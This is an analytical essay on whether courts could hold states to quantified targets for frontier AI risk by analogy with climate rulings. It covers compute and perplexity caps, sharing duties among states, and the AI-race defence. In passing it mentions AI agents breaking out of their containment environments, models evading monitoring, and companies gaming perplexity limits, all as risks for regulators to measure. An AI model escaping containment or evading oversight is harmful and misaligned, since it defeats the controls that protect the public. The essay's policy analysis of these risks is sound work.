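Because the probability is hard to estimate, a government might prefer to limit something easier to observe. One option is to set capability thresholds, like those that companies promised in Seoul to define. A threshold could apply to a model's ability to help people with a basic technical background make and use biological weapons. The tests with novices could quantify this ability, and a state could, for example, prohibit the release of any model that more than doubles the novices' success rate.

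A threshold of this kind applies to each model separately, so ten models just below it do not count as one above it. It is more like a speed limit than a budget. That may suit AI better, since a single model could cause a catastrophe. But the number of models still matters, because each one gives attackers another chance to find a weakness in the safeguards. A state that only checked models one by one could let the total risk grow as more companies reached the threshold.

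Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, looks more like carbon because a state can add it up across companies. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why it also seemed to track capability. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger. These runs took enormous quantities of chips and energy, which regulators could monitor, and the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do.

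That relationship has weakened. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. He said such a threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵.

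This is a problem for compute caps. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figures include later training as well as the first stage, and worried that they undermine proposals for international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. Even so, any fixed cap would loosen as training became more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to train an equally capable model, lowering the cap tenfold would make up for about two years of progress. A carbon budget would have the same problem if each tonne of carbon dioxide warmed the planet three times as much as it had the year before.

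A state could revise the cap often, which would fit the Court's requirement (d) to keep targets up to date. But to know how far to lower it, the state would have to test what new models can do, and with those results it might do better to regulate capabilities directly.

### Could a state set a target for incidents?

Governments could also measure the rate of accidents and near misses, such as how many times per million tasks an AI agent breaks out of the computer environment meant to contain it. A target to halve that rate every two years would fit requirements (b) and (c) well, because it would set intermediate goals and produce evidence of progress. It would also give companies a reason to investigate causes. But a company that looked hard for incidents and reported them honestly would appear more dangerous than one that did not look, so a state would need inspections as well as reports.

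The greater difficulty is that a low rate of small incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a constant yearly risk as high as about 50%. To show from the record alone that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, a government would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

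### Could labs limit how far AI exceeds human ability?

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed another kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

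OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for models.

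OpenAI's chief scientist makes the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of data. If so, prediction is a good place to look for underlying progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural metric for many possible systems of limits.

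Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The most serious is that perplexity captures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which teaches it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

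*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz finds that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

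According to 凤凰网科技's summary in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen their scores at almost no cost, without weakening their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

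The third objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models will depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for reinforcement learning, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a related problem, also from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

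Perplexity would also be an awkward basis for a national target. Companies use different data and divide text into pieces differently, so a court could not compare their scores directly. The scores also cannot be added into a national total. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, so a perplexity score cannot measure how far a model exceeds human ability in the ways that matter. A limit would need other tests for that comparison.

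Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. The last three are closer than loss to the dangers a state would want to control. But there is no known way to convert a score on an index of overall capability into deaths or the probability of a catastrophe, and the score can rise quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its public index accelerated by 90% in April 2024. If a state set interim targets for such an index several years ahead, as climate laws do, the targets could be obsolete long before they fell due.

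### Is uncertainty a good excuse for having no number?

A government could reasonably object that any number for AI risk would be a guess. The Court rejected a similar argument from Switzerland about carbon budgets, partly because Switzerland had not tried to calculate one. It noted that the IPCC had stressed the importance of such budgets and that European Union climate law provides for indicative ones. It also said that Paris Agreement pledges could hardly make up for the lack of a budget (paragraph 571).

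But the objection is stronger for AI. The Swiss dispute was mainly about how to divide a global total that scientists had already estimated. The experts' answers ranged from 0.26 gigatonnes to a budget that ran out in 1999 because they had different views of fairness. For AI, experts disagree about the size of the danger. A court could choose a cautious figure from the range, but it would have little basis for calling it correct.

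The judges' criticism that Switzerland had not tried to quantify its emissions limits would still apply to AI risk. A government could ask experts for estimates, publish the range and the reasoning behind it, and explain the measurable limits it chose as a result. It would then have a good answer to anyone who demanded a particular ceiling. A government that refused to estimate the risk at all would be in a much weaker position, especially if it had signed declarations about catastrophic AI risk.

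The worry about gaming is harder to dismiss, because a bad target for AI could do harm. A carbon budget that is somewhat too generous still pushes a country to burn less fuel, whereas a limit on perplexity might push companies towards a more dangerous kind of training. Under a ceiling on probability, a developer could submit an estimate of 1 in 60,000, and the regulator might be unable to tell whether the real figure was 1 in 600. Officials who trusted the estimate could approve a model they would otherwise have examined more carefully.

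But standards without numbers can be gamed too. A developer might, for example, promise to write a convincing safety case, which is an argument that its system is safe. Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is less vulnerable to gaming than such a promise because it at least involves a concrete measurement. They would accept a limit on perplexity as one part of a wider set of rules. Using several measures makes gaming harder, since a company that deliberately worsened its perplexity score would still have to pass tests of what its model can do.

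It is uncertain whether the Court would accept a set of limits as "another equivalent method". Pavli's explanation seems to require limits that add up to a global total. These would not, but insisting on this would make little sense for AI. A court could more usefully ask whether the limits are binding, whether outsiders can check them, and whether the state tightens them when the evidence changes.

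Even a rough target would require information that governments often lack. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves voluntarily, and companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. A state would therefore need the legal power to make developers hand over their measurements and test results before it could set a credible target.

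## How would the duty be shared among states?

A government needs to know its share of the common effort before it can set a national target. The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges held that each state must do its share of the work on climate change but gave no formula for calculating it, and national courts have mostly avoided choosing one. Frontier AI poses a more basic problem because it has no equivalent of the remaining carbon budget to divide. States could still share the cost of making AI safer, probably according to wealth, but the states that control the relevant developers, chips or customers have to do most of the practical work.

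### What did the Court take from the climate treaties?

The Court's idea that each state has its own share of responsibility comes from the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in the 1992 UN climate convention. Every state has duties because climate change is a shared problem, but those duties differ because states have contributed to it unequally and have different resources. The convention listed the industrialised countries, including Switzerland, and expected them to take the lead. The Paris Agreement relies less on such lists. It requires every party to submit a plan and applies the principle in light of national circumstances.

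When the European Court of Human Rights applied the principle in paragraph 442, it mentioned states' capabilities but not their past emissions. The treaty principle covers both, so the omission is weak evidence that the judges thought past emissions irrelevant. In paragraph 547 they allowed for "all other relevant factors" in each state's path to neutrality.

The judges came closest to a formula for sharing the duty when they compared Swiss policy with an equal share of emissions per person (paragraph 569). They wrote that the policy allowed more emissions than "even" that share, which suggests that they considered equal shares generous to a rich country, but they did not adopt equal shares as a rule.

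*Neubauer* (2021), the German ruling that the judges endorsed in paragraph 571, deals more fully with disagreement about the formula. Young climate activists and others had challenged Germany's climate law before the Federal Constitutional Court. The ruling, *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, recognises a duty to protect life and health against the risks of climate change.

An official advisory council had calculated that Germany could emit another 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020. This was Germany's share, by population, of a global budget with a 67% chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. Germany would use up most of its share by 2030 even if it met its legal targets. The court accepted that the figure was uncertain, partly because no treaty sets out how to divide the global total, and it did not strike down the 2030 target for being too generous. But it held that disagreement about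 the formula did not let Germany choose whatever share it liked, and that parliament had to take the estimate into account.

According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the Act was unconstitutional only because it did not sufficiently specify emission cuts from 2031 onwards. If Germany used most of its carbon budget by 2030, staying within the rest would require drastic restrictions on people's freedom. The court could therefore use a rough budget to find that a plan was missing, but not to find that a target was too low. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* criticises this reasoning, arguing that the court never overcame the uncertainty about how to distribute the global budget fairly.

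### How much does the formula matter?

An equal share of the global carbon budget per person gives Switzerland the 0.44 gigatonnes from 2020 that the association calculated. Dividing the budget according to existing emissions, which climate lawyers call grandfathering, gives about 0.4 gigatonnes, because Switzerland has about 0.1% of both the world's emissions and its people. Switzerland has little heavy industry and imports many of its goods, so it gains nothing from grandfathering. The Netherlands would gain, because it has about 0.2% of the world's people and 0.3% of its emissions.

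Accounting for historical responsibility makes the Swiss budget much smaller. If we start counting in 1990 instead of 2020, the total to be shared is about 1,400 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide, made up of the roughly 1,000 the world emitted from 1990 to 2019 and the roughly 400 it had left. Switzerland's 0.11% share is 1.54 gigatonnes, but it had already emitted roughly 1.3, which leaves about 0.24. An earlier starting date would probably leave even less.

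A rule based on ability to pay divides the required cuts among states, rather than the remaining emissions. Switzerland produces about 0.8% of the world's economic output, so if the world had to cut its emissions by 10 gigatonnes a year, Switzerland would be responsible for 80 million tonnes, about twice as much as it emits. Even if it eliminated all its own emissions, it would still have to pay for cuts abroad.

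Renske Natté, who studies the role of science in climate litigation, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Fair Share in Greenpeace Bonaire* (2026) that responsibility and capability, unlike grandfathering, reflect the equity principles of international law. Natté calls equal shares per person, which ignore wealth and past emissions, more controversial.

People who disagree about how to calculate each country's fair share can still agree that a particular country is doing too little. Sonia Seneviratne and Andreas Fischlin, two Zurich climate scientists who intervened in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, conceded that science alone could not determine a country's exact fair share, but said that every criterion required Switzerland to contribute more than the average country (paragraph 393).

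### The Bonaire ruling

A Dutch court has since addressed the question directly, in a case Greenpeace brought against the Dutch state on behalf of residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands. According to Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026), it was the first recorded case in which a Dutch court applied the *KlimaSeniorinnen* framework.

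Greenpeace wanted the judges to enforce a particular fair share. Houthoff's *Rechtbank verplicht Staat tot scherpere emissiedoelen en klimaatadaptatieplan voor Bonaire* reports that one of Greenpeace's alternative demands was for the Netherlands to reach net zero within a budget of 448 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2024. At its current rate of emissions, the country would use that up in about four years.

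The Hague District Court (2026) ruled on 28 January that the Netherlands had violated Article 8, partly because its climate policy did not make an equitable contribution to limiting warming to 1.5°C. It also found that the state had discriminated against Bonaire's residents by adapting the island to climate change much more slowly than the European Netherlands. But it refused to impose the figures Greenpeace sought.

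The judges read recent UN climate decisions as requiring industrialised countries to cut emissions by at least 43% between 2019 and 2030, and found strong indications that the Dutch target was lower. They agreed with Greenpeace that rich countries owe more than this minimum, but held that a state could make the extra effort by helping other countries reduce their emissions or adapt, instead of cutting its own emissions faster (paragraph 11.13.4).

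The judges then examined how the government had justified its policy. The government had not adequately disputed that the policy assumed emissions per person well above the global average. The judges did not consider grandfathering unlawful in itself, but they faulted the state for relying on a method that it admitted was controversial without explaining why the result was fair. They also faulted it for not saying clearly how much of the global budget it was claiming, although they agreed that it could do this without a formal carbon budget.

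The court gave the state eighteen months to legislate binding targets for the whole period to 2050 and to disclose the remaining emissions on which it bases its policy. Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt, in Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026), call this a dialogue-oriented remedy. The judges declared the old targets insufficient, left the government to set new ones, and kept open the option of reviewing its reasons later. In the earlier *Urgenda* case, by contrast, Dutch courts had ordered a cut of 25% by 2020.

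The ruling has weak points. De Jong and van Asselt object that the judges treated the 43% as binding, although governments had only "recognized" it in a non-binding text. Natté adds that the figure is global, so it is hardly a fair share for a rich country with high emissions. Natté also doubts that states can rely much on cuts abroad. More recent analyses put the remaining global carbon budget at 130 gigatonnes from 2025 for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. Several rich states may also try to pay for the same cheap reductions.

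The state appealed, but it has to carry out the orders in the meantime. *Government is not addressing Bonaire climate change ruling* (Quell, 2026) reported in July that the state was not taking the necessary measures, citing an investigation by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. On 24 November the Court of Appeal in The Hague largely refused to suspend the orders, so the targets are still due by 28 July 2027 (Gore-Langton, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*, 2026). The judges exempted international aviation and shipping because Greenpeace had made no claim about them (Dagblad010, *Hof*, 2026). The appeal itself was still pending when ministers wrote to parliament on 4 December (Dutch government, *Klimaatzaak Bonaire*, 2026).

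Courts elsewhere have been cautious too. In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court required emissions targets for 2031 to 2049 but left the 2030 target in place, much as the German court had done. In February 2025, Sweden's Supreme Court held that a claim by young people demanding that Sweden do its fair share was inadmissible as framed, so it did not rule on the fair-share question.

In his June 2026 Verfassungsblog article, Judge Pavli listed fair shares, and the methods for calculating them, among the questions that have yet to reach the European Court of Human Rights. If the Bonaire approach survives the appeal, the court could use it to review a state's share by asking whether the state has explained its formula, without choosing one itself.

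### What is there to share in AI?

Climate negotiators can divide either the remaining emissions budget or the required cuts. For AI, nobody knows how much danger the world can tolerate, so only the second approach has a rough equivalent. States could divide the work and cost of reducing the risk, such as testing models, inspecting developers, tracking chips and preparing for accidents. No AI treaty obliges them to do so according to responsibility and capability, so a court would have to find another legal basis for the duty. If it found one, it could consider at least four ways of dividing the effort.

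Hosting AI developers is the closest counterpart to responsibility for emissions. If the duty were shared on that basis, most of the effort would fall to the United States and China. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe. Among the Convention states, Britain and France would have large shares because of Google DeepMind and Mistral, while most others would have almost none. Dividing the duty this way makes sense for inspections, because the host state can send officials to the company's offices. It makes less sense for costs, because a company can move its headquarters and people everywhere would benefit from the inspections.

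Dividing the duty by how much AI computing power each state hosts in its data centres gives similar results. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers put about three quarters of their computing power in the United States and about 15% in China, though it covered only a fraction of the world's total. Chips are easier to count than dangerous research projects, and a host state can require data centres to identify their large customers. But the same chips can forecast the weather or train a frontier model, and the developer renting them may be in another country.

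A state might also owe more because it controls something that developers need. The Netherlands has ASML's chip-making machines, and the European Union has a large market that few companies would give up. Such control is a form of capability, unrelated to how much the state has contributed to the danger, and is almost impossible to express as a percentage.

Wealth is the simplest basis for sharing the duty, and it fits the Court's emphasis on capabilities in paragraph 442. The UN already sets its members' contributions mainly by national income. If the duty were shared by wealth, Switzerland would owe a substantial amount despite having no frontier AI developer. However, money would not give the Swiss government access to a laboratory in California.

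### Who would pay for a joint testing body?

Suppose the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Switzerland set up a joint body to evaluate frontier models and monitor incidents, at a cost of €100 million a year. They could split the bill by population (about 69, 18 and 9 million people) or by GDP (about $3.96, $1.32 and $1.00 trillion in 2025, according to International Monetary Fund estimates).

Splitting the duty by compute is harder because no country has a complete public count of its AI chips. One stand-in is the number of chips in each country's largest public research supercomputer in 2025. Britain's Isambard-AI had 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, and Switzerland's Alps had 10,752 of the same type. The Dutch machine, Snellius, had about 640, many of them older.

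| Basis | United Kingdom | Netherlands | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | €72 million | €19 million | €9 million |
| GDP | €63 million | €21 million | €16 million |
| Chips in the largest public supercomputer | €32 million | €4 million | €64 million |

Switzerland's share would be seven times as large under the compute rule as under the population rule. That would be a strange result, since scientists use the Alps supercomputer largely for research and weather forecasting. Swiss universities have also used it to train a language model, Apertus, but the model was well behind the leading ones.

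The compute figures are also unstable and leave out private data centres. In September 2025, Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a supercomputer near London with about 23,000 chips. Adding that project to the British total, without allowing for its newer chips, would reduce Switzerland's bill from €64 million to €27 million and raise Britain's to €71 million.

Each government would dislike a different formula. Britain would pay the most if costs were divided by population, and Switzerland would pay the most if they were divided by public compute. The Netherlands would probably pay the most if they were divided by control over the chip supply, though the three would have to find a way to measure it. GDP is the most sensible compromise for costs because it changes slowly, statisticians already measure it, and it reflects what each country can afford.

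The choice of formula matters less here than for climate change, because €100 million is only about 0.002% of the three countries' combined GDP. A government could easily pay its share and still not do anything difficult, such as forcing a developer to open its models to the testers.

### What if the least careful developer determines the risk?

A more serious objection is that safety efforts do not add up the way emissions cuts do. If one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, extra care by everyone else may achieve little. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this problem in 1983 with the example of a low-lying island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall, and the lowest stretch determines how well the whole island is protected.

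Suppose that four developers each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a fifth has a 1 in 100 chance. The total risk is about 1.004%. Halving the risk from each of the first four would lower the total to about 1.002%, while halving the risk from the fifth would lower it to about 0.504%. The second reduction is 250 times as large, so a rule that required every state to cut its risk by the same percentage would waste most of the effort states put in.

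The objection is not quite right, though, because the separate risks still add up. The careful developers' improvements help a little, and they would help a lot if all five developers were equally dangerous. Some efforts also protect people no matter who causes the accident. Every regulator can use a better test for dangerous capabilities, and a hospital prepared for an engineered pandemic can respond whichever company's model it began with.

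The objection does show that states should not all do the same thing in different amounts. They could instead divide the duty by role. States with developers would inspect them, states with data centres would check who rents the chips, and the Netherlands would consider AI risk when licensing exports of chip-making machines. States with large markets would set conditions for selling models there. Rich states without much of an AI industry would pay for testing and help poorer states prepare. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works in a similar way. Its members contribute mainly according to their means, and its inspectors go where the nuclear material is.

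The climate rulings give some support to dividing the work among states. The European Court of Human Rights expected each state's path to lower emissions to depend on its own circumstances, and the Hague court accepted that a rich state can meet part of its extra duty by helping other states. By analogy, Switzerland could meet much of its share of AI safety work by funding evaluations in Britain, provided that this also protected people in Switzerland. However, the Hague court still required a minimum of action at home, and nobody has defined the equivalent minimum for AI.

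Sharing the duty by role also leaves part of it undone whenever a state refuses to do its share. If the careless developer is in a country outside the Convention, European states together might remove only a small part of the risk, and the real-prospect test would be harder to meet than it was for Switzerland's emissions.

Governments would also be tempted to choose the roles that suit them. The Netherlands might offer money for testing because that is easier than refusing an export licence, much as a high-emitting country prefers grandfathering, a formula that protects its existing emissions. A court could respond as the Hague judges did to grandfathering. It could ask why a country with such unusual influence over the chip supply had decided not to use it, without having to assign the Netherlands a role.

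## Can a state excuse inaction by pointing to the AI race?

A government that does not want to do its share can also argue that doing so would be useless, or even harmful, while competitors abroad carry on. People who make this race argument often conflate three claims: that their country contributes too little to the danger to matter, that developers elsewhere will do whatever a rule prevents at home, and that restraint will let someone less careful take the lead.

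The *KlimaSeniorinnen* judges rejected the argument that one state's share of emissions is too small to matter. They did not have to decide whether others would fill the gap if a state cut back, which is a better defence and one that a Dutch appeal court has accepted in a case against Shell. Climate law offers little help with the argument that a safety rule would let a less careful rival get ahead. This argument is the most serious because, if it is true, the rule could leave people in more danger than before.

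### Why did a small share not excuse Switzerland?

The Swiss government argued that its omissions could not cause the women's suffering "on their own", because every state emits greenhouse gases (paragraph 346). The European Court of Human Rights replied with a rule about responsibility and a rule about causation.

Under the rule about responsibility, each state answers for its own share, whatever other states do. The judges took the idea of a share from the climate treaties (paragraph 442), but they supported the rule with cases unrelated to climate (paragraph 443). In *M.S.S. v. Belgium and Greece* (2011), Belgium sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, which detained him in degrading conditions and then left him to live on the street. The Court held Greece responsible for how it treated him and Belgium responsible for sending him there. The judges also cited the UN's International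 Law Commission, whose commentary on state responsibility discusses several states that each pollute the same river. The International Court of Justice has since reasoned about climate change in much the same way.

The principle that one state's fault does not excuse another's therefore does not depend on the climate treaties, and a court could already apply it to AI.

On causation, the judges explained that they could not ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" Switzerland's failure (paragraph 439). Each country's emissions are only part of the cause, so every country could escape responsibility under that test. They instead applied the real-prospect test (paragraph 444), which is met if reasonable measures would have had a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm.

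The test was originally meant for cases like *O'Keeffe v. Ireland*. Louise O'Keeffe was about nine when her teacher abused her in 1973. A parent had complained about him two years earlier to the priest who managed the school, but the complaint never reached the police or the education ministry, because the state had no procedure to make sure it did. Nobody can know whether a proper procedure would have stopped the teacher, but the court held Ireland responsible because it would have had a good chance.

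The Dutch courts addressed the small-share claim before Strasbourg did. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, wanted the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% by 2020. The government objected that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperatures and that the Netherlands could not solve the problem alone. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Convention nonetheless obliges the country to do "its part".

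In Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence for a physical reason and a strategic one. Every tonne a country avoids emitting leaves more room in the world's carbon budget, so "no reduction is negligible" (paragraph 5.7.8). And if courts accepted the defence, every country could escape responsibility by pointing to its own small share or to other countries' failures. If courts refuse it, people can hold each country to account, and the chance that all of them contribute is greatest (paragraph 5.7.7). The appeal court had made the related practical point that Urgenda could not summon every other state before a Dutch judge.

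The strategic reason applies to AI at least as well as to climate change. The physical reason does not, because AI risk has no equivalent of a carbon budget, in which one country's restraint leaves more room for others. But a state that hosts a frontier developer seldom has a negligible share of the risk. If a British rule stopped a company in London from releasing a model that could help people build biological weapons, it would remove an identifiable danger, which no Swiss climate law could do. A state without a frontier developer has to rely on domestic measures that limit the damage.

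### Critics of the real-prospect test

Scholars who do not dispute the danger of climate change have criticized the test. Stoyanova points out that before 2024 the Court had applied it inconsistently, and only in cases that did not involve many contributors around the world. She also finds it odd that the judges made a point of rejecting "but for" causation, because the Court had already rejected it in 2002, in a case about children whom social services had failed to protect.

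Her main objection is that the judges then applied no causation test at all when they found the violation. They spent about four and a half pages applying their principles to Switzerland but never asked whether a particular measure Switzerland had not taken would have had a real prospect of reducing a particular harm. They could avoid the question because they had defined the duty by a distant aim, net neutrality, and because they had ruled the four women's complaints inadmissible, which left no specific injury to trace back to the state.

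*The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* accuses the Court of having "creatively re-interpreted" its case law. Under the older cases, a state was responsible only if it had measures available that could really have helped the applicant. Even if Switzerland had done everything the judges asked, the applicants' circumstances would not have materially changed, because the heat in Geneva depends on the whole world's emissions. The article nonetheless treats most of the rest of the judgment as consistent with earlier environmental cases.

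These critics are right that *O'Keeffe* does not fully support the ruling in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. Deciding whether preventing a small part of the warming counts as "mitigating the harm" requires choosing how far responsibility should extend, and the judges gave little explanation for their choice.

An AI case could avoid this weakness or make it worse, depending on the state. The United Kingdom might be able to greatly reduce the probability of an accident at a London laboratory, which would satisfy even the older, stricter version of the test. Portugal could do little about an accident in California, and a court that followed the critics' advice might conclude that Portugal had no measure with a real prospect of preventing it.

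Stoyanova also objects that the Court never considered what the emissions cuts would cost or what harm they might do, although it said, as it usually does, that it would not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. This objection matters more for the race argument because a government that opposed an AI rule could present the loss of a technological lead as that kind of burden. *KlimaSeniorinnen* does not show how the judges would weigh that loss.

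### Will someone else fill the gap?

If a country cuts its emissions by a tonne and everyone else continues as before, global emissions fall by a tonne. *Urgenda* fully answers a government that objects in this case that others are still emitting. But if someone else emits an extra tonne because the first country cut its emissions, the global total stays the same. The Dutch Supreme Court was considering the argument that others would continue to emit, not that they would emit more in response.

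Whether replacement is complete matters under the real-prospect test. If it were, the measure would have no prospect of altering anything, and the state could argue this while fully accepting paragraph 444.

Dutch judges considered replacement in a case that the environmental group Milieudefensie brought against Shell. In 2021 a district court ordered Shell to cut its emissions, including those from customers burning the fuel it sells, by 45% between 2019 and 2030. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in *Shell plc v Milieudefensie* (2024). It accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on a percentage for a single company. It also reasoned that the part of the order covering customers' emissions might not work.

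About a third of those emissions came from oil and gas that Shell produced itself. The other two thirds came from fuel that Shell bought from other producers and resold. Shell could therefore have met its target by giving up some of this trade. The producers would then have sold the same fuel through someone else, and customers would still have burned it. Shell's expert gave the example of Enron, a large energy trader whose bankruptcy in 2001 affected the spot market in oil for only a few months. Milieudefensie answered that Shell also owns tankers, refineries and storage, and is much harder to replace. The judges replied that a new seller could hire those services, if necessary from Shell.

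Dutch law requires claimants to have a sufficient interest in the order they seek, and judges test this by comparing what would happen with and without it (paragraph 7.102). Milieudefensie failed the test because it had not shown that less resale would lower emissions. The judges agreed with *Urgenda* that any reduction helps, but they doubted that this order would produce one. Milieudefensie also argued that the order would make other companies more cautious about investing in fossil fuels, but the judges called this too speculative (paragraph 7.109).

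According to research cited by Milieudefensie's experts, if the United States stopped issuing new licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of American production lost. Other producers would therefore replace much of the lost fuel, but not all of it. The Hague Court of Appeal thought this research was of little help in assessing one company's sales, but accepted that competitors absorb a production limit less easily than a sales limit (paragraph 7.107).

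The ruling may not last, because Milieudefensie has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, repeating that a court ruling would not reduce customers' overall demand for fuel. According to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), the court's advisers should give their opinion by the end of 2026, and the judgment should follow in the first half of 2027. In April 2026 the group started a second case, demanding that Shell stop drilling for new oil and gas fields. The replacement argument is weaker against claims about production like this one.

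### Is AI more like reselling oil or producing it?

A rule that only stops one company from selling an existing kind of model resembles a limit on resale. Rivals can serve the extra customers almost at once if they have enough chips to run the models, because copying software costs almost nothing. In this respect, replacing the lost supply is even easier for AI than for oil.

A rule that delays the creation of a new capability is closer to a limit on production. Another developer has to do the research and train a model before the capability exists, which takes months even for a strong competitor. The rule may only postpone the danger, but the delay has some value if governments and researchers use it, for instance to learn how to contain the new model or to repair the software it could attack.

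Many safety rules do not reduce the supply of AI. If a state makes developers protect their models from theft, customers can keep buying the same services, so there is no unmet demand for others to supply unless the rule is so expensive that customers leave. The order against Shell was different because Shell could comply only by selling less or selling something else.

The Dutch judges' order could bind only Shell, so competitors remained free to take over its customers. A state's legislature, by contrast, can impose the same conditions on every company that sells in its market, including foreign ones. The judges in *Shell* distinguished a restriction across a whole region from a restriction on one company. The claim that other companies would replace the restricted ones is weaker when the market is larger, so the European Union could rely on it less than Switzerland could.

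### What if the rival is more dangerous?

American officials have made the claim about a less careful rival most bluntly. In a May 2025 interview, the *New York Times* asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. He said he did not know, and worried that if China did not pause too, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Two months later, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, subtitled *Winning the Race*, which called unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative.

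Anthropic made a more careful version of the argument when it revised its safety policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is the strongest form of the race argument because it starts from the premise that the technology is dangerous and uses that danger as a reason to keep developing it.

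Companies also cite the race when they oppose rules that have little to do with catastrophes. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, an exception in copyright law. European leaders mostly worry about investment. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France's President Macron promised simpler rules and said that Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. A court considers such economic interests when it weighs a measure, but they are not evidence that the measure would endanger anyone.

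Climate change has no close equivalent of the claim, because one country's emissions cuts do not normally make another country's emissions more dangerous. The nearest is an argument about coal in the Shell case. If Shell supplies gas to a factory that used to burn another company's coal, the emissions linked to Shell rise but the world's total may fall. A strict limit on Shell could therefore do harm. This was one of the judges' reasons for refusing to apply the 45% figure to the company (paragraphs 7.75 and 7.79).

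### A worked example

Imagine that a developer at home and a rival abroad are competing to build a very powerful AI system, and that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Without a safety rule, the home developer has a 70% chance of leading, and a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A rule would halve that risk to 1%, but it would also slow the company down and cut its chance of leading to 60%. If we call the rival's risk *R*, the total risk is:

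Without the rule: 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × *R* = 1.4% + 0.30*R*

With the rule: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × *R* = 0.6% + 0.40*R*

The rule removes 0.8 percentage points of risk from the home developer and adds 0.10*R* from the rival, so it makes the world safer only if *R* is below 8%.

| Rival's risk if it leads | Total risk without the rule | Total risk with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 4% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
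| 8% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 12% | 5.0% | 5.4% |

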